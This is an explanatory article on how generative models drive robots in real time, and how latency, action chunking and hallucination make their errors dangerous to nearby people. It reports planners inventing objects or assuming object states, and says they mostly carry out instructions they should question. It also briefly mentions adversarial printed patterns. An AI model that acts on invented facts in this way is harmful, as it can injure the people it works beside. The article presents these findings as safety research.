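# Hallucination, data bias and adversarial perturbation in generative models that control robots in real time

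## How do generative models control robots in real time?

A generative model is a neural network that learns patterns from many examples and produces new examples of the same kind. Chatbots produce text this way, and image generators produce pictures. Since about 2022, roboticists have used the same methods to produce movement. The network takes camera images and an instruction such as "clear the table", and its output drives the motors of an arm or a humanoid. *Generative AI Agents in Autonomous Machines* (Jabbour and Janapa Reddi, 2024) describes this as a step from virtual to physical agency. The same kind of error that misleads a chatbot's reader with an invented fact can injure someone when it occurs in a robot.

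A robot arm that clears plates and glasses from a table could hit the hand of a person reaching across it because of hallucination, data bias or an adversarial perturbation. If the cause is hallucination, the model outputs a path that fits an empty table, although the hand is plainly in the camera image. If it is data bias, the model never learned to steer around a hand because its training recordings showed only tables with nobody at them. If it is an adversarial perturbation, someone has deliberately laid a printed pattern on the table that shifts the model's output towards the person. A single collision can have more than one of these causes.

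### Where the generative model sits

The earliest of these systems used the generative model as a planner. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to SayCan, which used a language model to choose high-level steps for a robot, and to Code as Policies, in which the model wrote the robot's program. To clear the table, a planner might output "pick up the glass, put it in the tray, pick up the plate", and other software would turn each step into motion. Google's current model of this type is Gemini Robotics ER 2. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents it as an advance in video understanding, tool use and the coordination of several robots.

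A vision-language-action model (VLA) goes from camera images and an instruction to robot movements without a written plan in between. It is one kind of policy, the general word for whatever maps a robot's observations to its next actions. Li and colleagues divide a VLA into three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into features, a language-model backbone combines those features with the instruction, and an action head turns the result into movement commands. Most VLAs learn by behaviour cloning, which means imitation of recorded demonstrations. Training minimises

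$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l)\Big],$$

where $o_{\le t}$ stands for the observations so far, $l$ for the instruction, $a_t$ for the action the demonstrator took and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy. In words, the network's settings change until the demonstrated actions become likely. The formula has no term for force or injury. Whatever caution the policy has, it has because the demonstrators moved cautiously, and that caution is dependable only in situations resembling the ones they recorded. The recordings are numerous all the same: the Open X-Embodiment collection holds about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. Google DeepMind's newest VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, dates from November 10, 2026, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable.

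A diffusion or flow policy generates a movement by refining random noise, much as an image generator produces a picture. Diffusion Policy popularized this method for robot arms, using it as the complete policy. Many VLAs now use it in their action heads.

World action models add a prediction of how the scene will change. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial, distinguishes four designs. One generates a video of the future, and a second module then works out which actions would bring it about. Another feeds the internal features of a video model to the policy, and a third generates video and actions together. The last uses video prediction only as an extra training task. The design affects how much computation is needed while the robot is running. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the examples of GR-1, which predicts images in training but needs only actions afterwards, and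 Seer, which has to predict the visual future every time it acts. In *$Z$-sight* (2026), switching off the prediction saves about 45 ms per run of the model.

NVIDIA's GR00T 2, released in November 2026, is an open world action model. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that it averaged 71% success across 50 tasks after one demonstration of each and 95% after five, and that Foxconn is applying it to server manufacturing. AI agents can also call GR00T 2 as a tool, running its skills in sequence and recovering from errors, which again places a planner above the policy.

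Many robots stack layers like this for speed. Figure's *Helix*, the humanoid maker's 2025 announcement of its first layered model, describes large vision-language models as general but slow and small robot policies as fast but narrow. The model put a slow network of about 7 billion parameters above a fast one of 80 million. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a third network below them, which is faster still, has 10 million parameters and keeps the robot balanced.

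### From camera frame to motor command

A VLA controlling a robot arm receives camera images and the arm's position, measured by sensors in its joints. In *Reflex*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) timed how long $\pi_{0.5}$, a widely used VLA, takes to turn these inputs into actions on an RTX 4090 graphics card. The vision encoder took 6.6 ms, the backbone 17.9 ms and the action head 26.3 ms, about 51 ms in all. These figures count only the graphics processor's work in an optimised implementation. In *Any2Act* (2026), the same model took 176 ms, including image preprocessing and the transfer of the finished actions. Published latencies for one model can differ by a factor of three, depending on the implementation and which steps are timed.

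What comes out is, nearly always, a position. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, note that almost all such policies output joint angles or a pose for the gripper, and leave force to the controllers underneath. A joint servo compares the target with the joint's actual position up to 1,000 times a second (1 kHz) and computes a torque. In its usual form the rule is

$$\tau = K_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) + K_d\,(\dot q_{\text{target}} - \dot q),$$

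where $q$ is the joint's position, $\dot q$ its speed, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ are fixed gains that set how stiffly the joint holds to its target. A faster loop then sets the motor current that produces this torque.

If a person's hand blocks the arm, the gap between target and actual position widens, and the servo's torque rises with it until something gives way or a limit trips, just as it would against a stiff drawer. The policy did not command that force and has no direct record of it. To keep people safe, engineers therefore have to make the robot gentle at a level below the policy, through force sensors, springy hardware or torque limits. *KinetIQ*, from the company Humanoid, describes a compliant 1 kHz layer that absorbs impacts in the company's robots.

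### How noise becomes a movement

A diffusion or flow action head starts from random numbers, one for each commanded value at each future time step. An arm with seven commanded values and 50 future steps needs 350 numbers, which at first describe meaningless jitter.

The training of a flow head is simple to state. Take a recorded movement $a$ and a set of random numbers $\varepsilon$, and blend them in some proportion $s$:

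$$x_s = (1-s)\,a + s\,\varepsilon.$$

The network receives the blend, the proportion and the backbone's encoding of the scene, and learns to output the difference $\varepsilon - a$, which is the direction from the movement towards the noise. While the robot operates, the head starts at pure noise ($s=1$), evaluates the network and takes a small step opposite to the network's output. It repeats this from each new point until it reaches $s=0$, where the numbers form a smooth trajectory. The humanoid policy in *$\zeta_0$* (2026) uses ten steps, as does $\pi_{0.5}$, while GR00T N1.7 uses four. Diffusion heads run the same kind of loop, but differ in how they add the noise and in what the network learns to predict.

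Models use this roundabout procedure because demonstrations disagree. Suppose half the demonstrators moved the gripper to the left of a jug and half to the right. A network trained to output one best guess tends towards a path between the two, which runs into the jug. Zhang and Deng describe this collapse of several valid actions into one as the main weakness of plain regression. Diffusion and flow heads can keep both options, and the random starting numbers determine which one the robot takes. The same camera image can therefore produce different movements on different runs, so a successful trial does not guarantee that the next one will succeed.

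The number of refining steps can be reduced in some policies with little loss of success. Lin and colleagues cut several policies to a single step and found that this changed success rates by at most 1.4 percentage points on LIBERO-Spatial, a simulated tabletop benchmark. On MetaWorld MT50, another simulated benchmark, using one step lowered success by up to 12.5 points, and using two or three steps recovered the loss. Diffusion Policy, however, failed with one step, though it kept most of its success with ten. *Technical Report* (2026) replaces the refining loop of GR00T N1.7 with a network that outputs the whole movement at once, with no random start. These comparisons measure task completion, not whether using fewer steps changes how the arm behaves near a person.

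### Why the model produces chunks

Smooth motion needs a new target every few hundredths of a second, and large models cannot run that fast. Jung, Moon and colleagues (2027), in *Beyond LLM Serving*, put the control period for tasks that involve a lot of physical contact at about 33 ms. The four models they measured took 117 to 396 ms per run on an RTX 4090 and 304 to 2,603 ms on a Jetson AGX Orin, a low-power computer that fits inside a robot. At one action per run, a robot would get 2.5 to 8.5 actions a second on the RTX 4090 and, at worst on the Orin, fewer than one every two seconds.

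Older VLAs were slow. OpenVLA generates actions one token at a time, as a chatbot generates a sentence, and needs seven tokens per action. Jung and colleagues measured 210 ms per action. A successor, OpenVLA-OFT, outputs a batch of actions in one pass and produces roughly 26 times as many actions per second.

Such a batch is an action chunk: a short sequence of future movements from one run of the model. The robot usually carries out only part of it before switching to a newer chunk, and the number of actions it does carry out is the execution horizon. For the arm to keep moving without a pause, those actions must last at least as long as the next run of the model takes:

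$$h\,\Delta t \ge T,$$

with $h$ the execution horizon, $\Delta t$ the time per action and $T$ the inference latency, the time between taking an observation and having the actions computed from it. The real humanoid in *$\zeta_0$* meets this comfortably. It carries out 24 actions of 20 ms each, or 480 ms of movement, and the model needs 212 ms on average to produce the next chunk.

Designers differ on how long a robot should act on each chunk of actions. Lin and colleagues give the example of a robot that takes 20 actions a second and carries out five per chunk, so it needs a new chunk every 250 ms. *Being-M0.7* (2026) produces 30 commands at a time for a humanoid that runs them at 50 per second, so each chunk covers 0.6 seconds. The robot in *Any2Act* carries out the first second of every two-second chunk. In *OpenWAM* (2026), the robot stops when its actions run out and waits for the next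 chunk, which takes about 170 ms on a fast graphics card. This pause allows clean measurements of the model but doesn't show how it would perform if the arm had to keep moving.

Besides giving the model more time, chunks reduce the number of decisions per task, so small errors have fewer chances to build on one another. However, once the robot starts a chunk, no new camera image affects it. Zhang and Deng point out that only the servo responds to a disturbance mid-chunk, and it responds by holding to the commanded positions. If the person at the table reaches out just after the camera frame is taken, the arm continues along a path computed before the hand was there. This is one reason delay makes every other fault more dangerous.

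The layers of a current robot run at very different speeds. The planner speed given is for the first Helix and comes from VIPS's teaching page *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*.

| Layer | What it outputs | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | goals, steps or code | 7–9 Hz in the first Helix | VIPS |
| Generative policy, new chunks | a sequence of future positions | about 1–4 per second in the examples above | *Any2Act*, *$\zeta_0$*, Lin and colleagues |
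| Generative policy, single targets | the next position | usually 5–50 Hz; 200 Hz in Helix 02 | Zhang and Deng, Figure |
| Whole-body controller (humanoids) | balanced joint commands | 50 Hz to 1 kHz | Humanoid, Figure |
| Joint servo | torque | up to 1 kHz | Zhang and Deng |

A planner that writes out steps can be even slower, because it only has to run when a step ends or goes wrong. The fastest layers respond within about a millisecond, but they work from joint positions and contact and have no representation of a person, so the slow layers have to recognise the hand.

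### What counts as unsafe

A movement is unsafe if it makes the robot collide with a person or a fragile object, press too hard, drop or mishandle something dangerous, or stop at the wrong moment. At the table, for example, the robot's arm can strike a person's wrist, pin their hand against the tabletop, let a carving knife slip, or freeze with the gripper closed on their sleeve.

Even a reliable stop helps only if the robot stops in a harmless posture, which is easy to overlook because stopping seems safe. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models designed to stop work when a person enters their operating area, but adds that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A robot's errors are also harder to correct afterwards than errors in text. Li and colleagues observe that a content filter cannot undo the misapplication of a surgical tool.

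Failing a task is different from causing harm. A robot arm can fail by leaving a glass where it stands and hurt nobody, or knock a person's wrist while clearing the table and still succeed by the usual scoring. Most experiments report success rates, and most use robot arms in simulation or in laboratories. Jung and colleagues ran 43,200 simulated episodes on LIBERO, whose tabletop scenes contain no people. A fall in success under some fault shows that the fault changes what the robot does. How often the changed movement would injure someone in a home or a factory depends on speed, force and who is within reach, which success rates don't measure.

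## Why does delay make a model's mistake more dangerous?

A robot continues a wrong movement until a better command reaches its motors. Suppose a VLA misreads one camera frame and directs the gripper at a person's wrist. If each action lasts 50 ms and the robot carries out five per chunk, it follows the wrong path for 250 ms before it can use a later frame to correct it. At half a metre per second, the gripper travels 12.5 cm in that time. Delay also causes errors when the model made none, because a path that was right for the camera frame can be wrong by the time the arm follows it.

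### What the robot does while the model computes

Under synchronous execution, the robot and the model take turns. The robot carries out its five actions, takes a new image, and holds its position and last gripper command until the next chunk arrives. It then starts with the chunk's first action.

Under asynchronous execution, the model computes while the arm moves. With a latency of 100 ms, or two actions, the robot takes the new image when two of its five actions remain and carries out those two while the model computes. The new chunk starts from when the image was taken, so its first two actions are out of date on arrival. The robot skips them and carries out the next five. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this schedule "lazy" in *VLALAGBENCH*, a benchmark of latency in VLAs. They also test a "continuous" schedule, in which the model starts a new run as soon as it finishes the previous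 one.

Under any of these schedules, a new image cannot change the actions the robot is already carrying out. For example, during five 50 ms actions, a camera running at 30 frames a second delivers seven more frames that have no effect on the arm's path.

The time the robot needs to respond to a sudden event therefore depends on when the event happens. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, work out the range. If $T$ is the inference latency and $E$ the time the robot spends on each chunk, the reaction time lies between

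$$T \text{ and } 2T + E \ \text{(synchronous)}, \qquad T \text{ and } T + E \ \text{(asynchronous)},$$

with every value in the range equally likely. The synchronous worst case occurs when a hand appears just after the robot has taken its image. The robot waits for the model, carries out a whole chunk that ignores the hand, and then waits for the model again. For $T$ = 100 ms and $E$ = 250 ms, the figures are:

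| | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest reaction | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Average reaction | 275 ms | 225 ms |
| Longest reaction | 450 ms | 350 ms |
| Time the arm moves on old information in the longest case | 250 ms | 350 ms |

Asynchronous execution shortens the average reaction time by only half the latency. It also removes the pauses, so in the worst case the arm spends 100 ms longer moving on information that doesn't include the hand. Hardware affects reaction time more than the schedule does. Lu and colleagues calculated that, with the shortest workable execution horizon, the average asynchronous reaction time for $\pi_{0.5}$ is 130 ms on an RTX 4090 and 470 ms on the cheaper RTX 4060.

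### How old is the observation behind a movement?

Observation staleness is the average age of the observation on which an action rests when the robot carries it out. Let $L$ be the latency in control steps and $h$, as before, the execution horizon. Under synchronous execution the first action of a chunk happens $L$ steps after the image, the second $L+1$ steps after it, and the last $L+h-1$. The average is

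$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=0}^{h-1}(L+i) = \frac{h-1}{2} + L.$$

With 50 ms steps, $h=5$ and $L=2$, this gives an average image age of 4 steps, or 200 ms. The last action in the chunk is based on an image 300 ms old. Lazy asynchronous execution has the same average, because skipping the first $L$ actions adds as much to the image's age as waiting for them. The continuous schedule lowers the average to $(3L-1)/2$ steps, here 125 ms, but the model must run without a break.

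In 200 ms, an object moving at 0.1 m/s travels 2 cm, while a hand moving at 1.6 m/s travels 32 cm. The 1.6 m/s is a walking speed. Designers following ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, assume it when the system does not measure how fast a person is approaching. The machinery standard ISO 13855 uses 2 m/s for a hand reaching over a short distance, and at that speed the hand travels 40 cm in 200 ms.

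### How far away would a person have to be?

Factory engineers have a calculation for robots that share space with people. Its aim, as *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* puts it, is to stop the robot before an approaching person can touch it. The result is the protective separation distance:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

- $S_h$ is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes.
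- $S_r$ is the distance the robot covers before it begins to brake.
- $S_s$ is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- $C$ is a margin for reach, since an arm can extend into the monitored area before the sensor registers a person there.
- $Z_d$ is the uncertainty in the person's position, for example from a coarse scanner.
- $Z_r$ is the uncertainty in the robot's own position, typically about 0.1 mm.

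*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* replaces the first three terms with speeds and times. If $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, they become

$$(v_r + v_h)\,t_{\text{react}} + \left(\tfrac{v_r}{2} + v_h\right) t_{\text{stop}}.$$

The factor of one half is there because a robot that brakes evenly averages half its initial speed.

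Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 m/s while the robot's arm moves at 0.5 m/s and needs 0.2 seconds to brake. If the stop depended on the VLA detecting the person, the reaction time could be the 350 ms in the table, and the two would have to be 1.1 m apart, before adding any margins. With a separate sensor that triggers the brakes within 50 ms, the distance falls to just under half a metre. Someone sharing a table with the robot is always within 1.1 m of it and often within half a metre.

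The formula should also use the worst-case latency rather than the average. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that functional safety standards call for worst-case execution times, including the effects of hardware faults. A busy graphics card or a poor wireless link can raise a VLA's latency far above its average, and an attacker can do so on purpose. Braking time is easier to control, because a robot that slows down as a person approaches can stop sooner, as *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* notes. Large, fast robots benefit most from this.

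### What does 100 ms of latency cost in tests?

Most robot benchmarks cannot show how delay makes a mistake more dangerous, because nothing in the scene moves while the model computes. Wen and colleagues modified four LIBERO tasks so that the targets moved. A simulated arm had to drop a package into a moving basket, set a bowl on a moving plate, pick a bowl off a moving cabinet, or open a drawer in a moving cabinet. The targets followed closed loops at constant speeds between 0.001 and 0.2 m/s. The team tested $\pi_{0.5}$, GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2 at latencies from 0 to 250 ms, with 200 trials per condition.

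When $\pi_{0.5}$ ran synchronously and the targets moved at 0.1 m/s, a latency of 100 ms cut success at setting down the bowl from 71.5% to 40.5%. Success at picking it up fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%. On nearly still targets, even 200 ms changed the results by only a few percentage points.

The tasks differ partly in how much error they allow. The bowl has to land within 3 cm of the plate's centre, and images that are 200 ms older use up 2 cm of that margin. Old images matter less for the basket because its opening is 12.2 cm wide. The harm there comes from pauses, which slowed the arm's average approach to the basket by 34% at 200 ms of latency and made the arm fall behind.

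Wen and colleagues fitted a formula that treats latency as if it made the target move faster. With their values for setting down the bowl, 100 ms of latency makes a plate moving at 0.1 m/s about as hard to hit as one moving at 0.146 m/s with no latency. Across tasks and schedules, the formula predicted the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ with a typical error of 5.7 percentage points.

Asynchronous execution recovered much of the loss in some cases. With the basket moving at 0.1 m/s and 200 ms of latency, the lazy schedule raised success from 48.5% to 81.5% for $\pi_{0.5}$, but only from 30% to 32% for GR00T N1.7. Neither asynchronous schedule consistently made up for 200 ms of latency when $\pi_{0.5}$ had to place or pick up the bowl. Latency also reduced success in a small test on a real arm. With the target moving at 0.02 m/s, raising the latency from 267 to 467 ms reduced successful grasps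 of a small bag from three in five trials to none, while the arm never failed when the target was still.

These experiments, too, measure task success and not injury. Placing a bowl 4 cm off the plate's centre fails the benchmark but is harmless at a table, whereas the same error could injure someone if the arm were carrying a knife past their fingers. The results show that the arm ends up in the wrong place, but they probably understate how far off it would be around people, because the fastest target moved at only an eighth of walking speed.

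An out-of-date image matters even when nothing else in the scene is moving, because the arm has moved since the image was taken. Jung and colleagues increased the overlap between computing and moving in simulations where objects stay still until the robot touches them. Tasks finished up to 3.9 times faster, but success rates fell for every combination of model and hardware, by as much as 56 percentage points. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking*, identify one cause. In training, all the actions in a chunk follow from the same image. In asynchronous operation, the first few actions come from an older chunk, so the arm may not be in the position for which the rest of the new chunk was planned.

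### Can the robot make up for the delay?

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) addresses the join between chunks. It describes an arm that is moving over an obstacle when a new chunk arrives with a path under it. Switching at once jerks the arm, and averaging the two paths can steer it into the obstacle. The paper's method, real-time chunking, freezes the actions that the robot will certainly carry out before the new chunk is ready. The action head then generates the rest as a continuation, much as image software fills a hole in a photograph. The method also pulls the later actions towards the old plan, with a weight that fades to zero. With this method, a two-armed robot could light a match despite delays of more than 300 ms.

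Real-time chunking makes the motion smooth, but it does not make the robot react to a person sooner. The frozen actions cannot respond to a hand, and the pull towards the old plan can weaken the response in the actions that follow. The original method also adds computation while the robot is running. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) avoids this extra computation by training the policy to continue from frozen actions.

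FASTER shortens the latency itself. Lu and colleagues found that the first actions in a chunk need less refining than the later ones, so their action head finishes the first action in a single step and sends it to the robot while still refining the rest. On an RTX 4060, this cut the average reaction time of $\pi_{0.5}$ from 470 to 372 ms and that of X-VLA, which spends more of its time in the action head, from 600 to 229 ms. In a table tennis test on a real arm, the synchronous robot failed to respond to incoming balls, and FASTER scored highest on both graphics cards. The backbone still has to process the whole image before the action head can produce the first action, which limits how much FASTER can shorten the reaction time.

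Another approach is to forecast the scene at the moment the robot will act. Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *FutureRTC*, first tested how much a perfect forecast would help. In simulation, they gave $\pi_{0.5}$ the true image and joint positions from the moment of execution, and success stayed at 96.6% however long the delay. The true image alone kept success above 95%, while the true joint positions alone barely helped, so the old image was the main problem for this model. Their method predicts the image features by shifting those of the arm along its planned path and filling in whatever the arm uncovers. It adds less than 4 ms per run. With a delay of 20 control steps, it succeeded in 88.5% of trials, against 73.7% for real-time chunking.

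The forecast, however, depends on the robot's own planned motion, which doesn't indicate whether a person is about to reach across the table. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may perform poorly in scenes dominated by other moving agents. In such a scene, it could show the policy an empty table when a person's hand is already there.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *React When You Need To*, tested a real arm with a real hand in its way. Their event-triggered method lets the robot follow long chunks while the scene is calm and starts a new run of the model early when the scene changes. A small network compares the current image with the one behind the present chunk, up to 15 times a second, and must register a change twice in a row. In the main test the arm carried a cube to a plate while an operator kept moving a hand into its path. Another task had the arm place an object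 on a plate that the operator kept moving. All methods used $\pi_{0.5}$, with 20 trials per setting:

| Execution | Avoided the moving hand | Whole task, moving hand | Whole task, still hand | Moving plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| Real-time chunking | 95% | 15% | 0% | 40% |
| Event-triggered | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85% |

The synchronous robot worked perfectly around a still hand but hit the moving hand every time. This is the clearest evidence so far that delay can make a competent policy hit people. Real-time chunking avoided the hand but usually failed to pick up the cube, apparently because frequent switches between chunks disturbed the grasp.

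Event-triggered inference succeeded in all 20 trials, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. Two detections in a row take 67 to 133 ms and running the model takes another 167 ms, so a hand moving at 1.6 m/s could cover 37 to 48 cm before the new chunk begins. The delay is longer if the hand appears while the model is already running, because the detector pauses during a run. The method also reacts to changes in the scene and does not check for the model's own errors. If the model misreads a still scene, nothing triggers an early run, and the robot can follow the bad chunk for about 1.5 seconds.

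### Why can't a person just press stop?

A person waiting for a light to come on takes roughly a quarter of a second to press a button. A supervisor has a harder task, because they must notice that an ordinary-looking movement has gone wrong, decide to intervene and then reach the button. They usually can't see the upcoming chunk of actions, so the first sign of the error is the movement itself. If all this takes half a second, a gripper moving at 0.5 m/s travels 25 cm before it starts to brake. If the supervisor is remote, it travels further because the video takes time to reach them.

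Fast human reflexes act on a person's own limbs and don't help someone operate a stop button. Zhang and Deng put the spinal stretch reflex at about 30 ms and the correction of a slipping grip at about 75 ms. Supervision works better against slow errors, such as a robot starting across the room with the wrong object.

A stop that comes in time can still cause harm. Stopping a robot may mean cutting the power, or braking and then holding position with the motors on. Either is usually fine for an empty arm bolted to a bench. But a walking humanoid can fall onto someone whether its joints lock or go limp, because its weight is beyond its standing foot for part of each step. Its balance controller therefore has to keep running after the policy has stopped.

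Stopping can also be dangerous when a robot is holding something. Some grippers open when they lose power, which could drop a pan or a knife. A gripper that keeps its last command holds the knife in place while a person's hand may still be moving towards it. Hard braking can throw hot coffee out of a cup. If the arm has already pinned a hand to the table, holding position keeps up the pressure. The safe response might be to put a foot down, lower the load or ease the grip, and the robot needs a controller that still works after the model has failed to do any of these.

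## What does it mean for a robot to hallucinate?

A language model hallucinates when it produces fluent text that is false or has no basis in its input, such as a reference to a book that does not exist. Roboticists have borrowed the word for robot output that does not match the real scene or is physically impossible. The output can be a written plan, a movement or a predicted video. Researchers measure hallucination differently for each type of output, so a hallucination rate means little unless the definition is given.

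### The kinds of hallucination

A planner hallucinates when its plan depends on an absent object or a false fact. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot told to put the knives in the dishwasher in a kitchen that doesn't have one. If the plan includes a dishwasher anyway, the robot may leave the knives in an empty cabinet or press on a bare wall. A planner might also wrongly assume that a stove is off and send the robot to wipe a hot burner.

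State hallucination concerns an object that the robot is supposed to be handling. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, define it as a pattern in which a VLA keeps generating actions that suit a state it has not actually achieved. It can occur at three stages:

- In a grasp hallucination, the gripper closes in empty space without touching the target.
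- In a transport hallucination, the gripper has failed to pick up the object but stays closed and moves on towards the destination.
- In a place hallucination, the gripper opens at the destination with nothing in it.

An action hallucination is a movement that breaks a physical or environmental limit, for example by bending a joint past its stop or driving the arm into a jug. Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, define it with a test $f_{\text{phys}}(s,a)$. The test gives 1 if action $a$, carried out in the true physical state $s$, respects every limit, and 0 if it does not. When $a$ is a whole chunk, every moment along the path has to pass. Because the action head starts from random numbers $z$, the definition gives a probability:

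$$H(s,c) = \Pr_z\big[f_{\text{phys}}(s,\pi_\theta(c,z)) = 0\big],$$

where $c$ is the model's internal encoding of the images and the instruction.

Plan hallucination extends this test to a whole task. A sequence of actions is a plan hallucination if any action fails the test or if the last one does not leave the world in a goal state. "Plan" here means the sequence of movements the robot carries out, not a planner's written steps. For example, if an arm breaks no limit but leaves the glass on the wrong table, its movements are a plan hallucination.

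A world model hallucinates when it predicts a future that the robot's actions would not bring about. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes three ways this happens. The model may distort the current image before it predicts anything, replacing an unfamiliar part of the scene with something familiar. It may predict much the same future whatever the robot does. Or it may predict an event that makes no physical sense, such as the ball in the video game Pong jumping back into play after a point is scored.

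A hallucinated future can also look entirely possible. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which a real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but a model given the same actions predicts a successful grasp.

### Where the borders lie

Lee and colleagues use contact as one test to separate hallucinations from ordinary failures. If the gripper touches a glass and the glass slips out, they count an ordinary grasp failure. If the empty gripper then stays closed and moves to the tray, that movement is a transport hallucination. The contact rule is easy to apply but somewhat arbitrary, because the same misjudgement of distance counts as a hallucination if the gripper closes just short of the glass but not if it brushes the rim.

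Mistakes about hidden objects are harder to classify. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes a simulated robot that has to put a bowl in the sink when the bowl is inside a closed cabinet. A planner built on a vision-language model planned to go to the bowl and grasp it, as if it were within reach. The bowl was out of the camera's view, so the mistake is partly an ordinary limit of perception, but the plan also treats a guess as a fact. The paper's own planner assigns some probability to the bowl being out of sight and opens the cabinet first, which works whether or not the bowl is inside.

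One way to distinguish hallucination from other faults is to ask whether the model's input contained the missing information. If a hand is visible in the camera image and the arm's path runs through it, the model has hallucinated. If a cereal box blocks the camera's view of the hand, the fault lies in perception. If the hand arrived after the camera captured the frame, the fault is delay. The formula for action hallucination does not separate these cases, because it compares the movement with the true state of the world, and all three paths hit the hand. For their main results, Soh and Lim assume that the action head receives everything relevant about the scene, so any invalid movement comes from the way the model generates movements. The distinction matters for repairs because a second camera could reveal the hand behind the cereal box, but the hallucinating model already had the hand in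 view.

Plan hallucination is the broadest category because it includes every failure to reach an achievable goal. Even a robot that runs out of time with one plate left has hallucinated, so the term means little more than "failure". *HaWMPO* (2026) uses a narrower definition for predicted video and states, "Task failure alone does not imply hallucination." For example, a video that predicts the arm will drop the cup is accurate if the arm does drop it.

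The term "hallucination", borrowed from text generation, is useful in robotics because it describes errors that can't be detected from the form of the output alone. Hallucinated text reads as smoothly as true text, and a robot arm can move as smoothly with an empty gripper as with a glass in it. In both cases, someone has to check the output against the world to find the error.

The drawback of applying the word "hallucination" to robots is that a movement, unlike a sentence, makes no claim. Lee and colleagues write of a "hallucinated belief", but their definition covers only behaviour. When an arm moves to the tray without the glass it was meant to carry, the network may falsely represent the glass as grasped. It may also just be repeating the usual order of movements from its demonstrations, without representing the glass at all, and this second fault would probably need a different repair.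 A hallucination is also not necessarily harmful, since an empty gripper that opens over a tray hurts nobody.

### What do planners do when the instruction does not fit the scene?

Chakraborty and colleagues gave 12 language models a household task and a text list of the objects in a simulated home, and asked what goals a robot should achieve. They then created 2,574 altered prompts in which the task and the list disagreed. The table covers VirtualHome, the harder of their two simulators, and gives the share of objects in the output that did not exist in the scene.

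| Model | Original prompt | Needed object removed | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5% | 22.8% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 7.6% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 22.4% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 16.6% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

When the scene was unrelated to the task, the correct output was no plan, yet models wrote goals such as putting a book on a shelf in a room with neither. When the soap and the washing machine were both missing, the output included the washing machine but not the soap. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to objects usually occurring together in the training data. Telling a model which objects it had made up helped only partly. For Gemma 2 9B, a small model, the hallucination rate with an unrelated scene fell from 52.6% to 38.2%.

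Some of the hallucinations the benchmark counts are harmless. In one set of prompts, the list used the word "pail", and a plan that used "bucket" counted as a hallucination. Other plans were unsafe even though they contained no hallucination. When asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom without one, a model planned to turn on the shower, which did exist. The study covers models from 2025 and earlier, and no robot carried out the plans.

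More recent planners, working from real images, also tend to go ahead with instructions they should decline or question. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) presents 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given, such as fetching a rubber duck when the image shows none or turning off a monitor that is already off. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of six models, declined or asked for clarification in 39.0% of cases. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, an earlier version of Google's robot planner, did so in 16.5%.

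When the prompt explicitly allowed the model to abstain and included examples, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6's abstention rate rose to 93.6% on a subset of 1,000 instructions. The model could evidently recognise most of the problems but followed the instructions by default. However, the benchmark contains no instructions that a robot should follow, so a planner that refused everything would score 100%.

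A model can also go ahead with an instruction without hallucinating. Yeke and colleagues sorted the errors of GPT-5.4 into groups. In the largest, with 964 cases, the model guessed which of several real objects was the target instead of asking. It hallucinated in the strict sense when it invented a target (430 cases) or assumed something about an object's state without evidence (134 cases). Another 287 plans began with a search for the missing object. The benchmark counts this as an error because the model has only one still image, but a robot that can turn its camera may be right to look.

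Agents that act step by step can also misjudge their progress. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten such agents and found that some stopped before reaching the physical state the task required.

### How often does a robot carry on without the object?

Lee and colleagues measured this in VLAs on pick-and-place tasks. They ran OpenVLA on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with changed lighting and backgrounds, and $\pi_{0.5}$ on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens. They identified hallucinations from the simulator's record of the gripper and the object or, on a real arm, from what they could observe. They then sorted the attempts into clean successes, failures with at least one hallucination, and failures with none.

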